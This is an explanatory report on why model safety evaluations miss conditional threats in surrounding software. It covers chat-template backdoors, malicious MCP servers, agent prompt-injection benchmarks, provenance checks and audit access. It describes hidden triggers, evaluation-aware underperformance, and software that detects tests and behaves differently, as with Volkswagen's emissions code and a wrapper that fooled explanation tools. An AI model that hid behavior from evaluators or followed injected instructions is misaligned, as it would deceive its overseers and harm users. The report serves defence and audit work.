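The same system could be much more practical for a company checking the 20 skills it uses. The company would have to investigate one or two false alarms on average, which would probably take less than an hour.

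## Do safety evaluations of models miss these threats?

Safety evaluations of models mostly miss these threats. When a company or a safety institute evaluates a model, it tests particular weights with particular prompts, tools and settings. That test usually doesn't include a harmful component in someone else's system. A test of the complete system does include it, but the component's payload can still stay dormant.

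### What an evaluation result covers

An evaluator's setup includes software $C_0$, which builds the model's input, and software $A_0$, which acts on its output by filtering answers and running tools. A customer who deploys the same weights $\theta$ has different software, $C_1$ and $A_1$. For a request $x$, the two systems produce

$$A_0(M_\theta(C_0(x))) \qquad \text{and} \qquad A_1(M_\theta(C_1(x))).$$

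The evaluator's system and the customer's system have only the model $M_\theta$ in common. The evaluator's result applies to the customer's system if the surrounding software is the same or if the differences don't affect the result.

For a single request $x$, the model will give the same answers with the same probabilities if $C_0(x)$ and $C_1(x)$ are the same sequence of tokens and both systems choose each new token in the same way. If the sequences differ by even one sentence, only further testing can show whether the evaluation result still holds. The same answer can also have different consequences depending on the tool that acts on it. A model's request to send an email is harmless if the email tool works as expected, but leaks the email if the tool adds a hidden recipient.

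Ordinary differences in the components around a model can affect its safety even without tampering. In its July 2026 system card for Claude Opus 5, Anthropic reports that the model handled harmful requests better with the system prompt from claude.ai, its chat product, than through the API without a system prompt. A company that built a product on the API and relied on the claude.ai results would overestimate its product's safety.

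Capability results carry over to the deployed system better than refusal rates do. Evaluators test the most a model can do, such as whether it could help someone make a weapon, and they try to get the best performance they can. A sentence hidden in a template is therefore unlikely to take the model far beyond what they saw. How often the model refuses harmful requests depends much more on the prompt.

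Evaluators also choose different settings for safety and capability evaluations. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 August Updates*, the company runs its safety evaluations at the lowest reasoning settings it deploys, because those cover most use, and its capability assessments at the highest. Both choices are sensible, but the safety scores do not cover the model at its highest setting.

### Absent and dormant components

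Suppose a bank downloads a converted copy of an open-weight model for its customer assistant. The developer's evaluation shows that the model answers questions about loans accurately. But the person who converted the model altered its chat template, which now inserts a false instruction whenever a customer mentions one kind of loan.

The developer's evaluators used the original template, so their test did not include the harmful component. Asking more questions, even about that loan, would not have revealed the problem.

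The bank then tests its own assistant with 5,000 questions. The altered template now processes every question, but none of them mentions the loan, so it produces the same text as the original template would. The bank's result is accurate for those questions but doesn't measure how the assistant responds when a question mentions the loan.

The bank has to test the exact files and services it will deploy to deal with a component that was absent from the evaluation. If the component was present but dormant, the bank has to look for the condition that activates it, by reading the code or by varying the inputs and the environment. The table applies this distinction to four cases described earlier.

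| Case | Test of the model alone | Test of the deployed product |
|---|---|---|
| Altered Claude Code extension | Component absent | Payload active, so monitoring could reveal it |
| Chat-template backdoor | Component absent | Payload dormant unless the phrase occurs |
| Claude Code's idle-session bug | Component absent | Fault dormant unless a session has been idle for over an hour |
| postmark-mcp before its harmful update | Component absent | Nothing harmful to find yet |

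Testing the deployed product is enough in the first case only.

A product can also pass a test while the harmful behavior is active if the effect is small or unmeasured, as happened with Anthropic's limits on answer length. Average scores can hide a rare payload, as with the altered retrievers, so the bank would have to read individual wrong answers to notice it.

### Software that recognized the test

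Volkswagen's diesel cars passed official tests of the complete product for years. American regulators measured exhaust in a laboratory, where a car ran on rollers and followed a fixed, published pattern of speeds. In a September 2015 notice of violation, the US Environmental Protection Agency described how the engine software recognized these tests from the position of the steering wheel, the car's speed, the engine's running time and the air pressure. The software ran the emission controls fully during a test but weakened them on the road, where the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides.

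The regulators tested the real car with its real software, so no component was missing from these tests. Repeating the tests would not have helped, because the trigger was ordinary driving. The trigger set $T$ contained nearly everything the cars did except the official test. As with the DevGating packages, the trigger was rare only for the testers.

Changing the test conditions exposed the cars. Researchers at West Virginia University put portable instruments in three diesel cars, drove them on ordinary roads, and reported in 2014 that two of them, both Volkswagens, emitted far more than the standard allowed. The measurements showed that the cars behaved differently on the road but not why, and Volkswagen blamed technical problems for more than a year before it admitted using the software.

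In *How They Did It*, Contag, Li and colleagues (2017) then found the explanation by reading the code in the engine's firmware. The software compared the distance driven over time with the profiles of official tests, but the documentation presented this condition as a function related to engine noise. An auditor who relied on the documentation would have had little reason to connect it with emissions.

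In the other case, from machine learning, the deceptive software was a wrapper around a model. *Fooling LIME and SHAP* (Slack, Hilgard and colleagues, 2020) studied two popular tools for explaining a model's decisions. Each tool makes many altered copies of a real record, such as a defendant's file, and observes how the model's predictions change. If changing the defendant's race changes the prediction, the tool should report race as important.

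The altered copies often combine details in ways that real records don't. Slack and colleagues trained a small classifier to tell the two apart and used it to choose between two models:

$$e(x) = \begin{cases} b(x) & \text{if } x \text{ looks like a real record} \\ h(x) & \text{if } x \text{ looks like an altered copy} \end{cases}$$

Here $b$ is a biased model that decides by race, and $h$ is a harmless one that uses an irrelevant feature. The complete system $e$ therefore discriminated against real people, while the explanation tool mostly received the harmless model's outputs. In an experiment with records of criminal defendants, LIME ranked the irrelevant feature as the most important instead of race. The deception worked less consistently against SHAP, which generates its altered copies differently.

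A much simpler check, sorting the system's decisions on real defendants by race, would have exposed the bias because the biased model used race alone. The explanation tools failed because they relied largely on the system's outputs for artificial inputs.

Neither case shows how often AI components recognize tests. Volkswagen knew the official procedure in detail, and Slack and colleagues knew how the explanation tools worked, but a plugin's publisher may know nothing about a particular customer's tests. Public benchmarks are more like the emissions test because anyone can read the tasks in advance. An auditor can reduce this problem by keeping some tests private and including requests from real use.

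### What agent benchmarks assume

Agent benchmarks place a model among tools and data, but AgentDojo, which Fogel and colleagues used in their template experiments, shows why they leave most of the surrounding software untested. Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues (2024) built it with 97 user tasks and 629 security test cases. In a typical security case, the agent reads an email or web page that contains an attacker's instruction, and the benchmark checks whether the agent obeys it.

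AgentDojo assumes that the attacker controls only some of the data that the tools return. It also assumes that the tools, the chat template and the orchestration code work as described.

This assumption keeps the benchmark focused on the agent. If a payment tool secretly changed the account number, the money would go to the attacker even if the agent did everything right, and the failed test would reflect a fault in the tool. But the assumption also limits what a good score means, because AgentDojo supplies its own simulated tools and doesn't test the email plugin that a company will actually use.

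Agent Security Bench partly relaxes the assumption by including an attacker's tools, but it measures only whether the agent chooses one. An agent that used postmark-mcp made a reasonable choice, since the user had installed that tool to send email.

The same assumption underlies the prompt-injection results that AI companies publish. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports that no attack on Claude Opus 5 as a browser agent succeeded in any of 129 test scenarios. In a more general test by the security company Gray Swan, the attack success rate after 15 attempts fell from 5.5% for Opus 4.8 to 2.0% for Opus 5.

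These are large improvements against instructions hidden in web pages and similar material. But zero successes in 129 scenarios is compatible with a true success rate of about 2%, if the scenarios are a fair sample of such attacks. The larger limitation is that these tests don't cover instructions in the system section, where a template backdoor puts them.

Benchmarks like AgentDojo can still help an auditor who replaces the benchmark's benign components with the ones under suspicion. Fogel and colleagues did this with the chat template, but they knew the trigger phrase. An auditor who ran the same tasks without the phrase would probably have approved the altered template.

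### What AI companies report

System cards now describe much more than a model answering questions, though they differ in how precisely they identify the software.

#### Anthropic

Anthropic tested Claude Opus 5.5, released in September 2026, as an agent in Claude Code and in computer-use settings, "without the additional safeguards we apply in production". The model refused a smaller share of malicious requests than any other model in the comparison. The finished product may do better, because the production safeguards can stop some requests that the model accepts.

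Leaving out the safeguards is therefore cautious if the concern is a malicious user, but not if it is a faulty or altered component, because the production system then contains software that the evaluators did not test. Claude Code also changes often, as the problems in spring 2026 showed, so a card would identify the tested system better if it gave the program's version and prompt as well as its name.

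Anthropic sometimes sells the same model in two configurations. According to *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), the two share an underlying model, but Fable has strong cybersecurity and biology safeguards that allow Anthropic to offer it to everyone. Only approved organizations can use Mythos. If a fault switched off Fable's safeguards under some condition, Fable users would then have something close to Mythos. Testing the underlying model could not reveal such a fault.

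Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) assesses conditional behavior in the model itself. It covers "context-dependent misalignment", meaning harmful tendencies that appear only in some situations, and separately considers deliberately engineered misalignment. Anthropic rates the expected harm from both as low, but lists as a limitation that some context-dependent forms may be harder to find and more harmful than it expects. Its safeguards for internal use include sandboxes and reviews of code changes, which could also catch some harmful changes to the surrounding software.

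#### OpenAI

Six days after publishing the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), OpenAI expanded its account of the limitations, writing that "the absence of observed failures does not establish reliability across settings". The statement concerns the model's alignment, but it applies equally well to a template or a plugin.

The first nine chapters of the card cover subjects such as jailbreaks, prompt injection, hallucinations, alignment and how well people can monitor the model's reasoning. One test involves a broken search tool. OpenAI lists it under avoiding deceptive interactions with users, so it apparently measures whether the model is honest when a tool fails. The test is useful because an honest agent can alert its user to a faulty component. But the agent can only report problems it notices, and a tool that secretly copies emails still returns a normal result.

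OpenAI's *Safety Overview* reports that the company also tried to predict the model's behavior by simulating more than 54,000 tasks from internal use of its coding agent, Codex. Real tasks are more varied than most benchmarks and harder to distinguish from normal use, which addresses the weakness that Slack and colleagues exploited.

If the simulation ran all the deployed software and the tasks were independent, a trigger that occurs once in 100,000 tasks would have about a 42% chance of appearing at least once in 54,000 tasks. A trigger that occurs once in 10,000 tasks would have over a 99% chance. These figures don't apply to conditions that never hold inside OpenAI, such as running on a customer's operating system or with a plugin that only outsiders use.

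OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (November 2026) has chapters on the model's internal deployment and on safeguards. A system card can also describe a whole product, as OpenAI's *ChatGPT agent System Card* (July 2025) does. It covers a browser, a terminal with limited network access, connectors to services such as Google Drive, and measures against product-specific risks. OpenAI built those connectors itself, but a customer who adds someone else's MCP server creates a system that the card does not describe.

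#### Google

Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (October 2026) has sections on runtime safeguards, monitoring after launch, and testing by outside organizations. Another section, on "evaluation awareness and deliberate underperformance", covers models that recognize a test and change their behavior. Volkswagen's software did the same without any intelligence. Google released another model, Gemini 4 Carbon, in November (Kavukcuoglu, 2026, *Gemini 4 Carbon is now available*). The results for Argon do not automatically apply to Carbon, even if the software around the two models is identical.

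#### Reviews of the surrounding code

All three companies discuss the surrounding software mainly as protection against malicious users or a misbehaving model. The GPT-6 Astra card's chapter headings on safety, robustness and alignment do not mention a review of chat templates, connectors or orchestration code, and neither do Google's headings on safeguards and misuse. Headings are weak evidence, since a chapter can cover more than its title suggests. The companies' security teams may also review this code without publishing the results, but a customer can't treat a good system card as evidence that they did.

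The software that runs the evaluations also needs checking. VentureBeat reports that Anthropic used Claude Opus 4.6 to debug its own evaluation infrastructure and analyze results under time pressure. A fault in that infrastructure could cause some failures to be recorded as passes, and people reading the scores would have no reason to suspect it. Faults in evaluation setups do occur, as when Anthropic accidentally connected a supposedly isolated cybersecurity test to the internet.

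### Is safety a property of the model?

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor would not expect an evaluation of weights to establish that a system is safe. In *AI safety is not a model property* (2024), they compare building a model that nobody can misuse to building a computer that nobody can use for bad things. In one of their examples, a model is asked to write a persuasive email, and the information needed to tell whether the sender is a marketer or a fraudster lies outside the conversation. They criticize several practices that assume safety is a property of the model, including companies' heavy spending on attempts to break a model's safeguards before release.

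Their argument concerns misuse by users. It applies even more clearly to altered components, since the same weights can be part of both an honest system and a dishonest one. But they prefer to put most defenses outside the model, which makes the outside software more important and a hidden condition in it more damaging.

Cullen O'Keefe replied in *AI safety is sometimes a model property* (2024) that some protections belong in the model and others in the system or the setting where people use it. The evidence on conditional behavior fits this milder view better. A chat-template backdoor works only if the model follows the hidden instruction, so a model that refused to send card details to unknown servers would block an attempt to steal them this way, whatever the template contained. Training the model could not have stopped postmark-mcp, because the tool copied each email after the model had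 finished its part.

### Evaluation and system integrity

Dave Banerjee, who works on AI policy at the research organization IAPS, argues that integrity deserves much more attention. In computer security, integrity means that nobody has made unauthorized changes, and Banerjee applies the term to the model, its training data, and the infrastructure for training and running it. He points out that a well-known RAND report argued for protecting model weights from theft, but no equivalent framework exists for protecting AI systems from tampering.

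Banerjee also describes an attack in which someone with access to the deployment infrastructure could replace the evaluated weights with a poisoned version. The evaluation results would still be correct for the original model, but they wouldn't apply to the deployed one. His remedy includes regularly comparing the deployed weights with a reference fingerprint. A fingerprint of the weights alone wouldn't detect an altered chat template, so the fingerprint has to cover the template and other components too.

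His main worry is poisoned training data, not wrapper code. He thinks attackers face a trade-off with ordinary backdoors in models. A trigger that occurs in many contexts does more harm, but testers would probably come across it before release. An obscure phrase is easier to hide but reaches fewer victims, unless the attacker can also plant it where it will do damage.

This trade-off is weaker for software, because a program can check its surroundings directly for signs that it is being tested, as Volkswagen's engine software did. Banerjee's reasoning about pre-release testing is therefore less reassuring for a plugin than for a model, unless testers closely reproduce real working conditions.

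### A division of labor

Microsoft makes the best case for current practice. It calls code tampering "a well-understood security risk" and treats ordinary software security and malware scanning as the first line of defense. It also recommends several layers of protection, including secure build and deployment systems, model evaluations, and monitoring in production. On this view, leaving code tampering to security teams is a division of labor rather than a blind spot in model evaluations.

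Safety evaluations of models do miss much of the malware in real incidents. A test of refusal rates, for example, doesn't check whether a Python package steals passwords. Security companies found the harmful agent-framework releases quickly with their own methods, and a better evaluation of the language model would not have helped.

The division works less well when the cause is in the code but the harm appears in the model's answers, as with an altered chat template or Claude Code's idle-session bug. Security staff can then reasonably treat the bad answers as the evaluators' problem, while evaluators treat the template or session code as a security matter.

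The deploying organization can best close this gap when it runs everything itself, because it has the exact files and can test them together with the model. With a hosted model, the provider holds the template and much of the surrounding code, so the customer can test only the service as a whole.

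## What do provenance checks and fuller access for auditors add?

Provenance checks show where a component came from and whether anyone changed it on the way, but not whether it is harmless, because a harmful update passes every check if the tool's own publisher signed it. Fuller access lets an auditor read the conditions inside a system and, in the best case, confirm that customers are using the version the auditor examined.

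### Hashes and signatures

A hash is a short fingerprint of a file. Changing one character of the file produces a completely different hash, and nobody knows a practical way to make two different files with the same hash using modern methods. If an auditor records the hash of an approved plugin, anyone can later check whether an installed copy is the same file. Cursor's users could have detected that their Claude Code extension had been altered by comparing its hash with that of Anthropic's release.

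Version pinning makes an installer use a chosen release instead of the newest one. Pinning to a hash is stricter than pinning to a version number, because someone may be able to put different contents under the same number.

Pins also have to cover the components that other components load. In October 2026, GitHub released a preview of lockfiles for its automated build service, and these lockfiles pin nested components too. The security company BoostSecurity tested them and reported in *Pinning the Unpinnable* that locked components stayed the same after their developers changed the originals. The company also found a flaw that let code from someone else's copy of a project pass as the project's own. GitHub fixed the flaw on its servers within hours.

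Pinning a file doesn't remove a dormant payload it already contains. If a company pins the measurement converter from the discussion of static analysis, the converter will still contact an outside address after March 1, 2027. Pinning doesn't work for a remote MCP server, because the company has only the server's address.

A hash also needs a trustworthy source, since an attacker who can replace a file on a website may be able to replace the hash beside it. A digital signature solves this problem. The publisher signs with a private key, and anyone can verify the signature with the matching public key.

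Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues (2025), in *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification*, describe a signature format for AI models from the Open Source Security Foundation. It lists the hash of every file in a bundle and signs the whole list:

$$\sigma = \operatorname{Sign}_k\big(H(f_1), H(f_2), \ldots, H(f_n)\big),$$

where $f_1, \ldots, f_n$ are the files, $H$ is the hash function and $k$ is the private key. The bundle can include weights, configuration files, tokenizers (which split text into tokens) and datasets. If it includes the chat template and someone replaces only that, verification fails even though the weights are intact.

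The format fits less well with how people share open models. A volunteer who converts a model to GGUF creates a new file, which the developer's signature doesn't cover. The volunteer can sign the new file, but that signature shows only that the volunteer released it. Google (2023) argued that with signing, a tampered model either fails verification or can be traced to the person who altered it. Tracing deters less if that person used an account opened for the purpose. The signature also covers only the listed files, so it would not have covered the separately loaded template in Fogel and colleagues' shopping demonstration.

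### Build records, inventories and rebuilding

A signature identifies the publisher but doesn't connect the file to any source code. A provenance record does. The service that builds the software signs a statement of which source it used, which build process ran and where. SLSA (Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts) is a widely used set of guidelines for these records. Its build levels are cumulative:

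- At Level 1, a provenance record exists.
- At Level 2, a hosted build service produces and signs the record.
- At Level 3, the service also isolates builds from one another and keeps its signing keys out of their reach.

The SLSA specification gives the example of Codecov, a code-testing company. An attacker used leaked credentials to upload an altered file to where customers downloaded it. A provenance check would have shown that the file did not come from the expected build.

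A component inventory, or software bill of materials, lists what a product contains. The SLSA specification compares the inventory to a food ingredient label, and SLSA to the safety rules that make the label credible. Two common inventory formats, CycloneDX and SPDX, now have fields for models and datasets. A useful inventory of an AI system would also list its chat template, retriever, system prompts, skills and MCP server addresses.

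Inventories are most useful after someone has discovered a problem. When security companies reported the harmful agent-framework releases, a company with an up-to-date inventory could quickly find out whether it had installed one. An inventory is much less useful for finding the problem, because it could have listed both halves of a DevGating attack, and the ordinary library that activated it, without showing that the three were connected.

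Reproducible builds provide a stronger test of the link between source and program. A build is reproducible if different people using the same source and tools get identical files. An independent group can then rebuild a package on its own machines and compare the result with the published copy. If someone tampered with the original build machine, the two files will normally differ. Many projects first have to remove harmless differences between builds, such as recorded build times.

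A chat template is plain text, so it needs no build. A retriever's weights are harder to check by retraining because parallel hardware often gives slightly different numbers each time. Banerjee proposes signed records of how a company trained a model and on what data, with a hash check at every stage. Such a record helps only if the training data and code were sound.

### A harmful update that passes every check

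A hypothetical MCP server books meeting rooms. Its fourth release is harmless. In the fifth, the publisher adds a few lines that send the publisher a copy of the notes for any meeting with more than ten guests. The publisher puts the new source code in its public repository, builds it on a Level 3 service and signs the result.

| Check | Result for the fifth release | What the result establishes |
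|---|---|---|
| Hash | Matches the published value | The customer has the file that the publisher released |
| Signature | Valid | Someone with the publisher's key approved the file |
| SLSA provenance | Shows the expected repository and build service | The service built the file from that source |
| Inventory | Lists the fifth release | The customer's system includes it |
| Reproducible build | Produces an identical file | The file matches its source code |

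The provenance checks all return correct results, and the tool still leaks the notes. The publisher of postmark-mcp could have passed the same checks. According to SLSA's description of threats, an attack by the producer "cannot be directly mitigated through SLSA controls". Customers need some other reason to trust the producer, such as an active community that reads the code.

A customer who had pinned the fourth release would stay safe until the next update, which leaves time for a review. The checks also make that review more reliable because they show that the file matches its source. An auditor can then compare the source of the two releases and find the added lines without worrying that the real program contains something else. The provenance record would be much less useful to the customer if the publisher kept the source private.

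Requiring a second person to approve each change can stop one dishonest employee. The latest version of SLSA includes a separate track for recording whether such reviews took place. Requiring approval doesn't help when the dishonest party controls the whole project.

### Valid records on malicious packages

In 2026, outside attackers also released malware with valid provenance. They exploited Trusted Publishing, a feature that npm introduced in July 2025 to replace the long-lived publishing tokens that attackers often steal. A maintainer tells npm which repository and workflow (an automated build script) may publish a package. When that workflow runs, it receives a credential that expires within minutes.

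On May 11, attackers published 84 malicious releases of 42 packages from TanStack, a family of JavaScript libraries. The malware then spread to more than 170 packages, including some from the AI company Mistral. SLSA (2026) explains that a badly configured workflow ran code that an outsider had submitted. That code altered a cache, which TanStack's release workflow later loaded. The attackers' code then took the publishing credential from the build machine's memory.

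The provenance records correctly showed TanStack's repository, release workflow and main branch. npm's built-in provenance meets only Level 2, although several reports described the records as Level 3. A Level 3 service would have blocked this attack by preventing one build from altering another's saved files. SLSA has an interest in defending its standard, but its explanation is specific, and it concedes that no rule about the records could have protected a build that was already running hostile code.

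Another warning sign was that both workflow runs publishing the malware failed, because a test step caught a problem after the packages had gone out. An alert for releases from failed builds could have shortened the attack by hours.

Three weeks later, an attacker published more than 30 malicious packages under Red Hat's name. *Trusted Publishing, Untrusted Branch* (Proulx, 2026) reports that the attacker used a compromised maintainer account to add a fake release workflow to temporary branches of the code. npm accepted the packages because its rule specified the workflow's filename but not the branch. Nobody checked the provenance records, which showed the temporary branches.

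A customer who accepted only releases from the main branch would have rejected the Red Hat packages but still installed the TanStack ones. So after confirming that a package's provenance is valid, the customer also has to compare the repository, branch and build service with the ones it expects. The problem continued after June. *Attackers Abuse npm Trusted Publishing in GHAPPIER Campaign* (Mascellino, 2026) describes another compromised package with valid provenance.

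npm now offers a way to put a person between the build and the public. Maintainers can restrict an automated workflow to submitting releases for approval, which requires a person to confirm with a second login factor. Under a change announced in GitHub's *Multiple trusted publishing configurations for npm* (2026), nobody can approve a submitted release until a malware scan finishes. With this restriction, TanStack's stolen credential could only have submitted the malware. A maintainer in a hurry might still have approved it.

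### The npm Trusted Publishing flaw

Researchers at Bloom Security found a weakness in how npm identified the repositories allowed to publish a package. GitHub gives every repository a number that stays the same when its owner renames it, but npm checked only the name until the first release from that repository. If a maintainer renamed or deleted the repository before that release, someone else could register the old name and publish new versions of the package.

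Zorz (2026), in *npm Trusted Publishing flaw exposed 1,500+ npm packages to takeover*, reports that Bloom counted more than 1,500 exposed packages with a combined total of over a million downloads a month. Bloom carried out the full attack on a package of its own. The release had a valid provenance record pointing to the attacker's repository, which had the name npm was configured to trust. An auditor would have had to compare the permanent numbers to see the difference.

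npm's documentation describes the fix. A new Trusted Publishing setting now expires unless the maintainer publishes through it within two days, and the first successful release binds it to the repository's permanent identity. This limits the risk to a short period. According to The Hacker News' *GitHub Tightens npm Publishing After Flaw Left 1,500+ Packages Vulnerable to Hijacking* (2026), Bloom reported the flaw on June 6. GitHub, which owns npm, announced the change on October 2.

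Bloom doesn't know whether anyone used the flaw in a real attack. Zorz points out that it is also unclear from GitHub's statement whether npm has bound older settings that had already been used to publish a release. An auditor who relies on provenance from before October should therefore check who owned the repository at the time.

### Thompson's compiler

All these checks depend on the tools that build and verify the software. Ken Thompson explained why this matters in his 1984 lecture *Reflections on Trusting Trust*, using the example of a compiler, the program that turns source code into a form a computer can run.

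1. Thompson changes a compiler so that when it compiles the Unix login program, it adds a secret password. Anyone who reads the login program's source finds nothing wrong, but the change is visible in the compiler's source.
2. He adds a second condition. When the compiler compiles a new copy of itself, it inserts both changes into that copy.
3. He builds this compiler once, installs it, and restores the original, clean source code.

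From then on, the clean source produces a compromised compiler, which compromises the login program. In this report's terms, the compiler is a component with two triggers, and it compiles every other program normally. Thompson concluded that no amount of checking source code protects someone who builds it with untrusted tools.

A reproducible build wouldn't necessarily expose this attack. If everyone uses the same compromised compiler, everyone gets the same compromised file.

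David A. Wheeler developed a reply called diverse double-compiling, first in a 2005 paper and then in his 2009 dissertation. It uses a second compiler to check the first. Let $c(s, X)$ be the program that compiler $X$ produces from source $s$. Suppose $A$ is the suspect compiler, $s_A$ is its published source, and $B$ is a compiler from somewhere else. The auditor compiles twice:

$$B_1 = c(s_A, B), \qquad B_2 = c(s_A, B_1).$$

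If $A$ is honest, $B_1$ and $A$ are different files, because different compilers produced them. But both follow the instructions in $s_A$, so they should give the same output when they compile the same program. The auditor therefore expects

$$B_2 = c(s_A, B_1) = c(s_A, A) = A.$$

If $A$ contains Thompson's hidden changes and $B$ does not, $B_2$ will lack them and the files will differ. Wheeler used the method successfully on real compilers, including GCC, and on a deliberately corrupted Lisp compiler from work by Wolfgang Goerigk.

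The test requires compilers that always produce the same output from the same input, and a suspect compiler that can reproduce itself from its source. $B$ can have ordinary bugs elsewhere as long as it compiles $s_A$ correctly and doesn't insert the same hidden changes. To evade the test, an attacker would have to compromise both compilers in matching ways, and an auditor can make that harder by repeating the test with more compilers. As with any reproducible build, a match shows only that the compiler corresponds to its source, which could still be malicious.

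Thompson's argument applies to AI systems because they also use compilers, including ones that translate models for particular chips. The architectural backdoors that Childress and colleagues described can enter at that step. Wheeler's test doesn't apply directly to model compilers, since two of them may round numbers differently and produce programs that legitimately give different results.

### What different kinds of access allow

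An auditor can apply few of these checks to a hosted product without the operator's help. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes three kinds of access. With black-box access, an auditor can only send inputs and observe outputs. White-box access includes the model's weights and internal calculations. Outside-the-box access covers material such as source code, documentation, training data and the company's own test results.

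"Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits" argues that queries alone make it hard to study the parts of a system separately, can produce misleading results and give little help in finding the cause of a failure. Much of the paper's case for white-box access concerns the model, where such access allows stronger attacks and a search for hidden abilities. For conditional behavior in the surrounding software, the source code and configuration are usually more useful than the weights, except when the component is itself a neural network.

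| Access | What an auditor can establish | What remains unknown |
|---|---|---|
| Queries only | How the system responded to the tested requests | Which component caused a response, and what happens under untested conditions |
| Source code and configuration | Which conditions the supplied copy contains | Whether customers use that copy |
| The same, plus evidence from production | That the audited copy was running at the time of the check | Later changes, and behavior hidden in weights or remote services |

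In the bank example from the discussion of safety evaluations, an altered chat template gives false information about one kind of loan. An auditor who can only query the system might find a wrong answer but couldn't tell whether the template, the retriever or the model caused it. With the template's code, the auditor can read the inserted sentence and the condition that triggers it. To show that customers are affected, the auditor also needs the hash of the template on the bank's live servers.

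Auditors can sometimes find malicious behavior through queries alone. Liu, Shou and colleagues exposed nine malicious relays without seeing any of their code. Reviewers with full access can also miss problems, as when Claude Code's idle-session bug passed Anthropic's own human and automated reviews. Access lets auditors read a condition, but they still have to recognize it in what may be a million lines of code.

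Companies have reasons to refuse auditors fuller access, since source code and weights are valuable and each additional person with access could leak them. Casper and colleagues suggest technical, physical and legal protections, such as letting auditors run tests remotely without copying the weights, or work at a secure site under a confidentiality agreement. These protections are probably easier to arrange for a chat template or a list of plugins than for weights.

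#### Showing that the audited version is in use

A company could give an auditor clean code and run something else. The simplest protection is to let the auditor compute hashes on the live servers, but the auditor then has to trust those servers to report the hashes correctly. Some processors support remote attestation, which means they can measure the software that a server loads and sign the result with a key built into the hardware. The server's operator can't easily fake this signed measurement, which the auditor compares with the hash of the approved build.

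Apple uses this method in Private Cloud Compute, the service it announced in 2024 for AI requests too large for a phone. It publishes a log of the software its servers may run, and a phone sends a request only to a server that proves it is running a listed version. In May 2026, The Hacker News reported that Google had expanded a similar public ledger to its Android apps. Google said the ledger ensures that the apps on a device are the ones Google intended to distribute. Such a ledger would expose a secretly altered copy of the software but not a mistake in the version the company released.

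Measuring only the program can also miss changes to an agent's instructions. If an agent downloads its prompts after it starts, as Codex does, those prompts can change while the attested program stays the same. The operator would have to log each prompt and routing rule as well.

#### Proposals for outside audits

Recent proposals go beyond access to a single model. *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (Longpre et al., 2025) calls for standard flaw reports, legal protection for good-faith researchers, and a way to notify every company affected by a flaw. Such notification would suit shared components, since one altered template or package can reach many products.

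*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage et al., 2026) proposes four assurance levels for audits of leading AI companies. The lowest involves a time-limited audit, while the highest involves continuous verification designed to work even if the company tries to deceive the auditor. Continuous checks would suit agent software because its developers update it often.

Current practice is more limited. For its August 2025 evaluation of GPT-5, METR received access to the model's reasoning and OpenAI's answers to questions about training. This is more than an ordinary customer gets, but METR had to rely on those answers, and OpenAI had to approve the report before publication. The evaluation concerned the model's abilities, so it did not replace a review of the software around the model.

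### Legal duties and voluntary guidance

The EU's AI Act requires companies that provide the most capable general-purpose models to evaluate those models, assess and reduce serious risks, report serious incidents and protect the models with adequate cybersecurity. The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, describes one way to comply. Signing it is voluntary, but the Act's requirements also apply to companies that don't sign.

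Under the code's safety and security chapter, companies commit to testing a model under conditions that match its expected use, including the tools and software it will work with. They also commit to using independent outside evaluators, with exceptions. But these commitments apply to the model's provider, and they don't require it to inspect a plugin that a bank later adds, or the bank to check its chat template. The Act has separate cybersecurity requirements for whole AI systems in uses it classes as high-risk, such as hiring.

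Another EU law, the Cyber Resilience Act, deals with software components more directly. From December 2027, manufacturers of software and connected devices will have to take care when they include third-party components and to keep an inventory of at least the top-level ones. A duty to report actively exploited vulnerabilities began in September 2026. An inventory of top-level components could miss a harmful package that another package installs. The law also leaves out many purely online services and non-commercial open-source projects.

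NIST's work on agents is guidance for most companies. In August 2025, NIST proposed versions of its standard security controls for AI, including single agents and groups of agents. The existing catalogue of standard controls already covers provenance, component inventories and checks for unauthorized changes. US federal agencies have to apply controls from this catalogue, but private companies usually do so by choice or because a contract requires it. In January 2026, NIST asked the public for information on securing AI agents, a request that created no new duties.

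OWASP, a nonprofit that publishes advice on software security, addresses these threats most directly in its *Top 10 for Agentic Applications*, released in December 2025. One entry covers supply-chain weaknesses in agents, including tools, prompts and other components that an agent loads while it runs. The recommended precautions include signatures, inventories and pinning prompts and tools to hashes. The list has no legal force, but a customer can make such measures binding on a supplier by contract, as SLSA suggests for its own levels.
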